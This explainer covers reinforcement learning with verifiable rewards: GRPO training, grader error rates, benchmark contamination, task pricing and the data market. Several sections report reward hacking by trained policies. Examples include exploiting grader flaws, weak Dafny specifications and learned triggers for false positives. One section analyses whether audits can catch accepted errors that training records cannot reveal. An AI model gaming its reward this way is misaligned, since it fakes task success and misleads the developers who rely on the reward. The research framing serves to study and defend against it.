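# Training data for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards: cost, accuracy and contamination

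## How reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses data

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains large language models on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts a task several times, an automatic check accepts or rejects each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make attempts like the accepted ones more likely. Developers use RLVR after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over a very large collection of text, and usually also after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to reproduce example answers.

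RLVR differs from an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in the source of the reward. In the older method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reserve the term RLVR for training on signals that can be checked automatically, such as unit tests for programs or exact matches between numbers.

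The term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" dates from November 2024. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training a language model after pretraining, replaced the reward model with a verification function that gave a fixed reward for a correct answer and none otherwise. Earlier researchers had rewarded models for correct mathematics answers and for programs that ran properly, but *Tulu 3* made training on such rewards one stage in building a general-purpose model. This stage used roughly 30,000 prompts, and the gains were modest. A model with 8 billion parameters improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while a 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%.

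In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) credit the Chinese company DeepSeek with making the method popular two months later. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) took a pretrained model, skipped supervised fine-tuning, and rewarded it only for correct final answers and a prescribed format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

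### One task through the loop

A task consists of a prompt and whatever is needed to check the response. For example, one problem that Guo and colleagues print concerns positive real numbers $a_1, \ldots, a_n$ that add up to 17. $S_n$ is the smallest possible value of $\sum_{k=1}^{n} \sqrt{(2k-1)^2 + a_k^2}$. $S_n$ is an integer for exactly one positive integer $n$, and the problem is to find that $n$.

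The answer is 12. A solver can show that $S_n = \sqrt{n^4 + 289}$, which equals 145 when $n = 12$. An RLVR task can leave out this derivation and include only the question and the reference answer, 12, which is stored so that a program can compare responses with it. Supervised fine-tuning would need a person or a model to write a full solution for the model being trained to copy, whereas in RLVR that model writes the solutions itself.

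The model being trained, called the policy, receives the prompt and generates several complete attempts, called rollouts. The rollouts differ because the policy picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has learned. Guo and colleagues generated 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions at every training step. They trained their first model for 10,400 steps, which makes about 5.3 million rollouts from a far smaller set of questions.

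A grader, which can be a program or a model, then decides whether each response is correct. A rule-based grader, made of fixed code, is enough for this problem. The prompt includes an instruction to put the final answer in a box. The code extracts that answer, standardizes its notation and compares it with the reference answer. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. Suppose two of the eight rollouts give 12 as their final answer.

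The training algorithm now has to turn eight rewards into eight instructions. The one that Guo and colleagues used is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each rollout against the others on the same task. The score of rollout $i$, its advantage, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group. With two successes in eight, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct rollout gets $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each incorrect one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The two positive scores exactly balance the six negative ones. Had only one rollout succeeded, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so a rare success counts for more. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every numerator is zero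 and the task contributes nothing to that step.

The update then changes the policy to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta D_{KL}$$

averaged over questions. Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of rollout $i$ under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. Raising $\rho_i$ pays when the advantage is positive, and lowering it pays when the advantage is negative. The clipping removes any further gain once the ratio has moved past a set limit, $\varepsilon$, in the profitable direction. The last term is a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

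GRPO is one of several algorithms that can do this. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a variant of proximal policy optimization (PPO), which *Tulu 3* used, that needs fewer computing resources. PPO trains an additional model, usually about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. Both algorithms need the same data: prompts and a way to check the responses.

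Nothing in this loop checks the reasoning, so a rollout that reaches 12 through two errors that cancel out gets the same advantage of +1.73 as a sound derivation. The grader can also make mistakes. A false positive is a wrong response that it accepts, such as a faulty program that passes the tests. A false negative is a correct response that it rejects, as when a crude text matcher compares "0.5" with a stored "1/2", an example from Gupta and Joshi. If the grader had wrongly rejected one of the two correct rollouts above, that rollout's advantage would have dropped from +1.73 to about −0.38, and the update would have made a correct solution less likely. An error in the reference answer has the same kind of effect. Errors in reference answers, or in the rewards computed from them, are usually called label noise.

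Researchers commonly measure the outcome of training with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) estimates it with less random variation by generating $n \ge k$ attempts per problem, counting the $c$ correct ones, and computing $1 - \binom{n-c}{k} / \binom{n}{k}$. For the example, with $n = 8$ and $c = 2$, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is about 0.79, so the same policy scores about three times as high with four attempts as with one. Tu and colleagues object to comparisons in which the trained model gets more attempts than the untrained one, because part of the reported improvement then comes only from extra sampling.

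### What makes a task verifiable

Mathematics problems suit RLVR because someone has already worked out the answers. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argues that this preparation makes many checks easy. A competition problem may take hours to solve, but anyone with the answer key can mark it quickly. According to Wei, a task is easier to train on when it has five properties: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict closely matches the solution's real quality, and solutions can be ranked by degree of quality. Most tasks with a single right answer lack the last property, although averaging many right-or-wrong verdicts partly makes up for it.

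Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe a second example, coding tasks built on a repository frozen when some of its tests fail. The policy has to fix the bug, and the grader runs the tests. Unlike the mathematics problem, this task needs an environment, the software setting in which the model acts. The environment here includes the files, the operating system and the tools for editing and running code. Tasks in office software work similarly. In a copy of a spreadsheet program, the policy might receive raw sales data and an instruction to build a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the resulting table with a reference solution. One spreadsheet environment can support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often supports just one.

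Proofs suit this method less well because they have no final number to compare, and two valid proofs of the same theorem may have almost no sentences in common. Guo and colleagues left proofs out of their training data because it was hard to determine whether they were correct. One option is to have the policy write proofs in Lean, a formal language whose software checks every step. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses that software to reward individual proof steps as well as complete proofs. However, someone must first translate the problem into Lean, and Gupta and Joshi point out that the software certifies only the formal statement. It does not check whether the translation matches the problem the author intended.

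The other way is to build a grader for proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians score model-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1 and trained a language model to predict the scores. That grader could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score but inventing the flaws, so they trained another model to check its criticisms. The resulting system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates. *QED-Nano* (2026) takes a simpler approach, using an off-the-shelf language model to grade each proof against a marking scheme. Proofs can therefore be used in training, but a fallible model or a formal translation has to replace the check in the first example, which was nearly certain and took little computation.

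Essays are hard to verify because readers disagree about what makes one good. Their facts are also slow to check; Wei notes that checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Software design falls between essays and tasks that are easy to verify. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the same unit tests while some of them make better engineering trade-offs. Because the tests reward all of these solutions equally, training doesn't steer the policy toward the better design.

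### Prompt, reference answer and grading

RLVR training requires prompts, reference answers (or an equivalent, such as a set of tests) and the grading of each rollout. These need not come from the same place, and their costs differ a great deal. Prompts are often plentiful even when answers or tests are not. Guo and colleagues collected 7,655 programming problems from two competition websites that did not publish their tests, so they had a language model write programs that generate test inputs. They then used people's old submissions to filter the tests, discarding those that failed correct programs and favouring those that exposed incorrect ones. *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 1,656,000 machine-written coding questions, of which only 380,000 ended up with usable tests.

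Prompts and reference answers are a one-off cost because the training run can reuse them, but every rollout has to be graded. Comparing a number with the reference answer takes almost no compute, while an LLM grader (a language model that judges responses with or without a reference answer) adds a model call for each rollout.

Traditionally, people create the tasks. They can write the prompt, solve it and build the grader. Barber and Denain heard that prices were mostly $200 to $2,000 per task.

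A stronger model can take over some of that work. Lu and colleagues gave GPT-5 textbook passages, forum proofs and coding answers that no rule-based grader could mark. GPT-5 removed a run of important reasoning steps, which became the reference answer, and wrote plausible wrong alternatives. The policy then had to pick the missing steps from a list, so grading only required matching a letter. They wanted new tasks because existing ones become less useful as training continues. Of 136,000 tasks used to train one small model, only about a quarter still produced both successes and failures.

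A stronger model can also supply entire solutions for a weaker one to imitate. This is called distillation, and it requires no reinforcement learning in the weaker model. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned six smaller models this way on about 800,000 samples. The same prompts can be used for distillation or RLVR, so distillation is a natural comparison when somebody claims that a particular set of tasks is valuable.

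LLM graders replace the checking code and sometimes the reference answer. While assembling those samples, Guo and colleagues used a language model to compare some responses with reference answers where they could not rely on fixed rules. However, they did not use learned reward models for reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks because they had seen reward hacking, in which the policy earns reward through a flaw in the grader without doing the task. When they trained against a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

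The cheapest source of reference answers is the policy itself. A developer with prompts but no answers can sample many rollouts and use the most common final answer as the reference. In the example above, if three of the eight rollouts had ended in 17 and only two in 12, 17 would have become the reference answer, and training would have reinforced the mistake. Whether this approach works therefore depends on how often the policy's most common answer is right.

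### Contamination

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for comparing models, and it measures ability only if the models were not trained on its contents. Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers, exact or reworded, in a model's training data. It can happen in two ways, which leave different evidence.

A model can memorise the answers to competition problems during pretraining, because the problems circulate on the web with their solutions. Guo and colleagues deleted any text that shared ten consecutive tokens with a benchmark question or its solution, which removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. They acknowledge that this filter misses paraphrases and that benchmarks released before 2024 may still have leaked.

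Benchmark questions can also leak in during later training, through the fine-tuning examples, the distilled solutions or the RLVR prompts. Fine-tuning on a leaked solution resembles pretraining in that the model learns to give the exact text a high probability. RLVR does not show the policy any solution text. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* that most existing tests look for text to which a model assigns unusually high probability, and that training on rewards does not necessarily have this effect. They found that such tests did little better than guessing on questions that had leaked only through reinforcement learning.

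The routes can also compound. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) compared models pretrained with and without leaked benchmark material, after giving both the same further training. Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO each widened the contaminated models' lead. If a policy has partly memorized the answer 12 from a web page, a little reinforcement, perhaps on different problems, may be enough to make it produce that answer reliably. Its benchmark score then rises without any improvement in its mathematical ability.

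## Mathematical analysis: useful tasks and grading errors

In GRPO, a task provides no training signal when every rollout in its group gets the same reward. The usefulness of a collection therefore depends on how many of its tasks the current policy sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so 100,000 tasks may be less useful than 5,000.

### How many tasks give a signal

Suppose that the policy solves a task with probability $p$ and that its $G$ rollouts are independent. All of them succeed with probability $p^G$, and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. The group contains both successes and failures with probability

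$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

With 16 rollouts and $p = 0.5$, this probability is about 1.00. With $p = 0.02$ it is about 0.28, so nearly three-quarters of the groups produce no training signal, although the developer has paid to generate and grade all their rollouts. Using 64 rollouts raises the probability to about 0.73, an increase of 2.6 times, but takes four times the computation. If $p$ is exactly zero, no number of rollouts helps. *VeriGate* (2026) calls this weakness of GRPO on hard reasoning problems "zero-gradient collapse".

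Suppose a collection has 10,000 tasks, of which the policy solves 6,000 in 99.9% of attempts, 3,000 in 0.1% and 1,000 in half. One pass with 16 rollouts per task yields about 1,140 useful groups, and about 1,000 of them come from the tasks the policy solves half the time. Gupta and Joshi mention DAPO, a variant of GRPO that filters the uniform groups out of the update. The developer still pays for the rollouts in those groups.

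The formula is symmetric, so a task with a 98% success rate is as unproductive as one with a 2% success rate. Training raises $p$, so a task that started at 0.5 gives less and less signal as the policy masters it. Some harder tasks become useful as this happens, but a collection needs a supply of them at the right level, which gives buyers a reason to specify difficulty when they order tasks. The small model that Lu and colleagues trained reached the point where only a quarter of its tasks still gave mixed results.

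Mixed groups also differ in value. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model how fast the success rate on one task changes under GRPO. The gap between the average advantage of a correct response and that of an incorrect one is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is largest for very hard and very easy tasks. Two other factors outweigh it. One kind of response is rare on such tasks, so the contrast seldom enters the update, and a probability close to 0 or 1 barely moves when the model's internal scores change. Each factor contributes $p(1-p)$, and the speed of learning is proportional to

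$$[p(1-p)]^{3/2}.$$

This expression peaks at $p = 0.5$, where it is about 46 times as large as at $p = 0.02$. The model treats each task separately, but a real policy uses the same parameters for all tasks, so training on easier problems may raise the success rate on a harder one above zero.

### Random grading errors

So far the grader has been perfect. Now let $r^*$ be 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, and let $\tilde r$ be the reward that a fallible grader gives. FPR is its false-positive rate, the share of incorrect responses that it accepts, and FNR is its false-negative rate, the share of correct responses that it rejects. An incorrect response earns FPR on average and a correct one earns $1 - \text{FNR}$. Both cases fit into one line:

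$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \text{FPR} + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}.$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward. FPR appears in every term, so it cancels, and what remains is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r_i - \text{mean}(\tilde r)] = J\,\big(r^*_i - \text{mean}(r^*)\big).$$

Random errors therefore multiply the difference in expected reward between right and wrong responses by $J$, known as Youden's index. $J$ is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for a grader that accepts right and wrong responses equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong responses more often than right ones.

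In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured two graders on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, the rule-based grader had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives ($J \approx 0.90$). The LLM grader had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives ($J \approx 0.50$). In the earlier group with two correct rollouts out of eight, a correct rollout's reward exceeded the mean by 0.75. On average, the rule-based grader would reduce this difference to 0.67 and the LLM grader would reduce it to 0.38.

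This calculation is exact only before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which grading errors also change. Rad and colleagues show that in a large group the gap between the average advantages of correct and incorrect responses becomes $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the fallible grader's rewards. The table shows the share of the error-free gap that remains for each of the two graders, calculated with their formula.

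| Policy's success rate | Rule-based grader ($J \approx 0.90$) | LLM grader ($J \approx 0.50$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 15% |
| 50% | 90% | 51% |
| 98% | 38% | 19% |

$J$ is a good summary only in the middle row. On a task with a 2% success rate, nearly all responses are wrong and the LLM grader accepts a third of the wrong ones, so fewer than one in twenty of the responses it accepts are correct. False negatives are harmful when nearly every response is correct, because most rejections are then mistakes. Rad and colleagues find that the remaining failure rate eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^2$, where $t$ is training time, if there are no false negatives, but only as $1/t$ if there are any.

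Grading errors also distort the count of useful tasks, because a developer sees how often the grader accepts responses, not how often the responses are correct. If the LLM grader's errors were independent, 99.9% of 16-rollout groups would appear to contain both correct and incorrect responses on a task that the policy never solves. The resulting updates would cancel out on average but would use computation and add noise.

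Rad and colleagues derive three regimes for training as a whole. The policy's success rate climbs towards 100% if $J$ is positive, drifts without direction if $J$ is zero, and falls towards zero if $J$ is negative. They summarize the first case as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise delays the result without changing it. Training with a grader with $J = 0.5$ takes about twice as many steps as training without noise. Based on the table, that estimate is reasonable for tasks of medium difficulty but much too low for hard ones.

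*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) uses a similar model of randomly flipped rewards but concludes that noise leads training to a worse end point. The difference probably comes from the penalty for drifting from the reference model. With that penalty, the policy settles where the reward's pull balances the penalty, and a smaller $J$ weakens that pull. Gupta and Joshi point out that Rad and colleagues' equations also give an intermediate resting point when they include the penalty, so longer training may not close the gap. Extra rollouts may not close it either. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, which tested small models, the loss in accuracy persisted as the number of rollouts per prompt grew.

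If the error rates are known, the shrinkage can be undone. The quantity $(\tilde r - \text{FPR})/J$ has the same average as the true reward, and Cai and colleagues base one of their two corrections on this idea. Dividing by $J$ also magnifies random variation, roughly doubling it at $J = 0.5$. The correction has to come after GRPO's normalization, which cancels any constant subtracted from all rewards and any rescaling of them. Their other correction needs only the false-negative rate, which they estimate during training by having a small language model recheck responses that the rules rejected.

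### Errors that affect a whole group

Independent errors are an extreme case. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, analyse the opposite extreme, in which the grader inverts all the rewards in a group at once. Replacing every $r_i$ by $1 - r_i$ turns each deviation from the mean into its negative and leaves the standard deviation alone, so the advantage $A_i$ becomes $-A_i$. If this happens with probability $f$, the expected advantage is

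$$(1-f)A_i + f(-A_i) = (1-2f)A_i.$$

At $f = 0.2$, the average advantage of a correct rollout in the two-in-eight group drops from +1.73 to +1.04. The direction of learning stays the same until $f$ reaches 0.5. The scaling here is exact even after normalization, unlike with independent flips, which can reorder the rollouts within a group.

Graders with the same error rates can give different training signals. Suppose one grader rejects all the correct responses in a group with probability 0.2 and, independently, accepts all the incorrect ones with probability 0.2. By Plesner and colleagues' formula, 64% of mixed groups keep their advantages, 4% have them reversed, and 32% receive identical rewards and so provide no training signal. Suppose a second grader instead flips every grade in a group with probability 0.2. It reverses the advantages in 20% of mixed groups and erases none. The average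 advantage is $0.6A_i$ in both cases, but the second grader pushes the policy in the wrong direction five times as often.

These results rest on assumptions that real training often breaks, such as the absence of clipping. When a rollout has already become much more probable, clipping prevents a further increase in its probability but not a decrease, so a flipped group no longer produces the exact opposite of the correct update. Rad and colleagues find that clipping has a negligible effect if the steps are small enough, so the problem grows with step size. Training may also include other rewards. Plesner and colleagues kept a penalty for programs in the wrong format, which gave the policy some guidance even when the test results provided none.

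Their model also draws new errors each time a task comes up, whereas a wrong reference answer causes misgrading on every pass. Rule-based graders also repeat their errors. A text matcher that rejects "0.5" because the reference answer is "1/2" will do so every time. An average false-negative rate of 10.4% could mean that every task loses a tenth of its correct responses, or that a tenth of the tasks lose all of them and the rest lose none. In the second case, $J$ is 1 for most tasks and 0 for the others, which are useless. As evidence of such clustering, Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between grading failures on eight rollouts of the same task, although shared difficulty may explain part of it.

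### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

The more serious assumption is that errors do not depend on what the policy writes. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. The probability of a systematic error also depends on the task or the wording, as when a grader accepts any response that contains a certain word. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce the feature that triggers it often enough for training to reinforce that feature.

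In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose software proves that a program meets its formal specification. The checking software worked correctly, but the reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1% partly because the models had found specifications too weak to require the intended program.

$J$ can be high even when most accepted responses are wrong. Suppose that on a hard task 2% of responses are correct and accepted, 5% are wrong but contain a trigger that the grader always accepts, and the other 93% are wrong and rejected. The false-positive rate is 5/98, so $J \approx 0.95$, which is higher than for the rule-based grader above. But five of every seven accepted responses are wrong, and each gets the same advantage as a correct one.

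*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives an idealized solution for GRPO in which each update multiplies the probability of every accepted response to a prompt by the same factor. The ratio of two correct responses to five accepted errors would then never change. If training continued until the grader accepted every response the policy produced, 29% of responses would be correct and 71% would be accepted errors. The false-positive rate would then be 100% and $J$ would be zero, so the error rate measured at the start would no longer describe the policy.

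Real outcomes can be better or worse than this. The test suites in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) accepted some wrong programs, but wrong programs did not become more common during training in any of three model families. Egashira and colleagues planted errors in an arithmetic grader. Some policies stalled and others collapsed, and the initial error rate did not predict which. The damage depended on how often the policy already produced the pattern that triggered the errors and on how much higher those responses scored than the rest of the group. Systematic false negatives were much less harmful, because the policy could learn to avoid the format that the grader rejected.

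Gupta and Joshi, whose search ended in September 2026, list the lack of a theory of exploitable errors under GRPO as the field's largest gap. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) supply part of that theory in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They analyse plain gradient ascent on the reward, without GRPO's normalization, and assume a fixed grader with no false negatives. Let $a$ be the probability that the grader accepts a response and $h$ the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The probability of a correct response is then $a(1-h)$. If $a$ rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while $h$ rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the reward rises but the probability of a correct response falls from 0.35 to 0.30. This could not happen in the model of Rad and colleagues, because a grader without false negatives never has a negative $J$.

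The difference arises because all responses depend on the same parameters. For correct responses ($C$), accepted errors ($E$) and rejected responses ($N$), let $s_C$, $s_E$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which a change of parameters most increases the logarithm of each group's probability. Moya and colleagues prove that the share of errors grows exactly when

$$(s_E - s_C)\cdot(s_C - s_N) + h\,\lVert s_E - s_C\rVert^2 > 0.$$

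The first term is positive if the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones favours accepted errors even more. For example, in programming, learning to produce output of the right type might help a shortcut more than a real solution. The second term is never negative and grows with $h$, so errors that are already common tend to become more common. A negative first term can outweigh the second, so a policy can leave a flaw in the grader unexploited.

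### Using a limited number of trusted audits

Moya and colleagues also prove that no monitor can detect these errors from the training record alone, meaning the prompts, responses, verdicts and quantities computed from them. The record would be the same if some of the accepted responses were wrong instead of right. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct responses. The proof covers the worst case, in which nothing else is known about correctness. It does not apply when someone reads a response and recognizes it as nonsense, because that judgment adds outside information.

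This kind of trusted judgement of an accepted response is called an audit. Few audits are needed to detect a problem. If 10% of accepted responses are wrong, 29 random audits have a 95% chance of finding at least one error; if 1% are wrong, it takes 299. Correcting the policy is harder, because training it directly against the errors found in audits can also suppress correct responses that resemble them. Moya and colleagues therefore remove from this correction any component that would change how fast overall acceptance grows. If the grader never rejects a correct response, a correction that reduces accepted errors without changing overall acceptance must increase correct responses by the same amount. This guarantee requires a correction strong enough to outweigh the effect of the reward and, in its basic form, audits that cover every accepted error the policy produces.

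Auditing only some of the accepted responses worked in the researchers' experiment. They trained a small language model to replace digits according to rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and the prompt contained a wrong answer whose last two digits were correct. After ordinary GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the researchers audited every accepted response, and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter of them.

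The flaw was simple, the audits were always right, and checking a quarter of accepted responses still takes many audits. A run of 5.3 million rollouts, like that of Guo and colleagues, would need about 660,000 if the grader accepted half. Egashira and colleagues tried a different schedule, replacing the faulty grader with a trusted one at regular intervals. According to Gupta and Joshi, using the trusted grader at one step in ten was enough to cause a delay instead of a plateau, but preventing collapse required it at every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

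## Interviews, prices and audits: tasks made by people

Writing a hard task usually requires someone who could solve it, and so does auditing it reliably. AI developers buy this expertise on a large scale but rarely publish what they pay or how much of the work is wrong. Most public evidence comes from interviews, analysts' estimates, press reports and statements by the sellers.

### Prices and specifications

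In January 2026, Barber and Denain published their interviews with 18 people who worked at start-ups that build environments, at the largest AI developers and at newer laboratories. Half spoke on calls and half answered by text or email. A founder who sells tasks and a researcher at a newer laboratory both said that tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each. In rare cases, especially complex software-engineering tasks cost $20,000. At these prices, commissioning people to write the roughly 30,000 prompts in the RLVR stage of *Tulu 3* would have cost at least $6 million.

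Environments cost extra. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts a copy of a simple website at about $20,000. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack. If each environment supports 200 tasks, that adds $100 per task for the website and $1,500 for the Slack copy. The cost per use falls further when a developer reuses the environment for later models, which Kourabi and Patel describe as normal practice.

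Price is a poor guide to quality, partly because it depends on whether the sale is exclusive. Two founders told Barber and Denain that an exclusive sale costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. A $2,000 task sold to one developer might therefore be no better than a $400 or $500 task sold to several.

Interviewees saw quality control as the main limit on how fast they could produce tasks. One founder said managing experts and checking their work was hard, but finding them was not especially hard. Another said this difficulty was holding back the company's revenue. Graders also need many rounds of repair. In a coding task, for instance, the policy may find the fix in a later version of the repository that the builder forgot to remove. Barber and Denain give no figure for tasks completed per week or for the share that buyers reject, so the interviews don't show how much quality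 control slows production.

A researcher also raised the problem of making sure that contractors are "not just using LLMs". If they are, the buyer pays an expert's rate for output that a model could provide for a few cents. The larger risk is to accuracy, because any mistake in a reference answer copied from a language model becomes part of the task, and a reviewer who consults a similar model may well approve it.

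Buyers also specify difficulty. Several interviewees wanted the policy to solve a task at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts. These requirements differ slightly, since a policy with a 2% success rate has a 73% chance of solving the task at least once in 64 rollouts and a 92% chance in 128. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the policy solves it in about 70% of attempts. Some buyers also want a few tasks that the policy has not yet solved, for use later in training. But a success rate of zero can also mean that the task is impossible or its reference answer is wrong. One founder would accept such a task only if a second person had solved it without seeing the answer.

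### Do cheap tasks waste compute?

Mechanize, a company that builds and sells software-engineering tasks, argues that developers should pay more for each one. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, start from the cost of the rollouts. They assume that a rollout takes 500,000 tokens, that a group has 64 rollouts and that a million tokens cost $15. One use of a task then costs

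$$\frac{500{,}000 \times 64 \times 15}{1{,}000{,}000} = 480 \text{ dollars.}$$

They also assume that a developer uses each task five times across research and production runs, which brings the total to $2,400. Barber and Denain cite this number as compute spent per task, but it was a projection for about a year ahead. In August 2025, when they made the projection, Erdil and colleagues thought that rollouts averaged about 100,000 tokens, which gives a total of roughly $500.

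Their argument is that data and compute complement each other. A developer who saves money on a task and then spends thousands of dollars training on it may waste most of that compute. They predicted that within about a year developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models. For 10,000 tasks, their projection gives these costs:

| | Tasks at $200 | Tasks at $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
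| Buying the tasks | $2 million | $20 million |
| Compute at $2,400 per task | $24 million | $24 million |
| Total | $26 million | $44 million |

Raising the price of a task from $200 to $2,000 raises the total cost, including compute, by only 69%, from $2,600 to $4,400. Suppose every $2,000 task is useful for training and some $200 tasks are worthless. If compute were free, the $200 tasks would be the better purchase as long as more than 10% of them were useful. With compute included, more than 59% have to be useful. The argument is therefore strong if the inputs are right.

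The inputs are open to doubt. Erdil and colleagues say DeepSeek-R1 was trained with a group size of 64, but Guo and colleagues report 16 rollouts per question. With 16, the compute cost per task drops to $600 and the break-even point to 31%. The $15 price is what customers paid for output from xAI's Grok 4. Erdil and colleagues treat it as the income a developer gives up by training instead of serving customers, which is correct only if the developer could have sold all that capacity at that price. Smaller models are also far cheaper to run. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025), a study of what it costs to get a correct answer, lists an open model with 8 billion parameters at $0.18 per million tokens. At that price, the same 160 million tokens would cost $29, and even a $200 task would cost about seven times as much as its compute.

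A developer can also avoid spending the full $2,400 on a worthless task by dropping any task for which all 64 rollouts get the same reward on the first use. By then the developer has spent $200 on the task and $480 on compute. With this screening, the cheap tasks are the better purchase if more than about 27% of them are useful. But screening would also discard about a quarter of the sound tasks that the policy solves 2% of the time.

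Screening doesn't catch a task whose grader accepts a shortcut, because its rollouts still earn mixed rewards. Such a task does more harm than wasting compute, so the case for careful construction is stronger here than the one Erdil and colleagues make. But this supports testing graders, and a high price doesn't guarantee that anyone has tested them. Erdil and colleagues present no training run that compares cheap and expensive tasks. Their company also benefits if buyers accept the argument, and the essay ends by advertising jobs building such tasks.

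### The market by late 2026

The prediction about prices has only weak support so far. In the interviews from January 2026, five months after the prediction, $2,000 was still the top of the usual range. In November, Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on Chinese data companies, reported quotes of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for a record of a user's actions and about 10,000 yuan (roughly $1,500 at about 6.8 yuan to the dollar) for a complete record of a piece of office work. These are Chinese prices, however, and a record of someone's work still needs a grader before it is an RLVR task.

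Revenue has grown much faster than the quoted prices. Mercor, a San Francisco company, hires lawyers, doctors, programmers and other professionals to write tasks and assess models. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarizes, in Chinese, figures that The Information obtained in July 2026 from one of Mercor's financial documents. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of the year, more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from developers of AI models. The company paid roughly two-thirds of its revenue, about $410 million, to the experts. In November, Foody (2026), who runs Mercor, announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion.

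Sellers' statements need checking even when they are precise. Foody said in 2025 that Mercor paid its contractors more than $1.5 million every day, according to *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, which also put the company's annualized revenue at roughly $500 million. The payments would total about $548 million over 365 days, more than the revenue, although Foody described the company as profitable. They would total $375 million over 250 working days, or 75% of revenue, which fits the gross margin of about 27% that 茄子 gives for 2025. "Every day" therefore probably meant every working day.

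Mercor's revenue can't be converted into a number of RLVR tasks, because it also includes evaluations and other expert feedback. The company has been moving towards environments. In July 2026 it bought Deeptune, a maker of training environments that had copied hundreds of business applications. When announcing the purchase, Foody said that the constraint on training "has shifted to the environments themselves" (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*).

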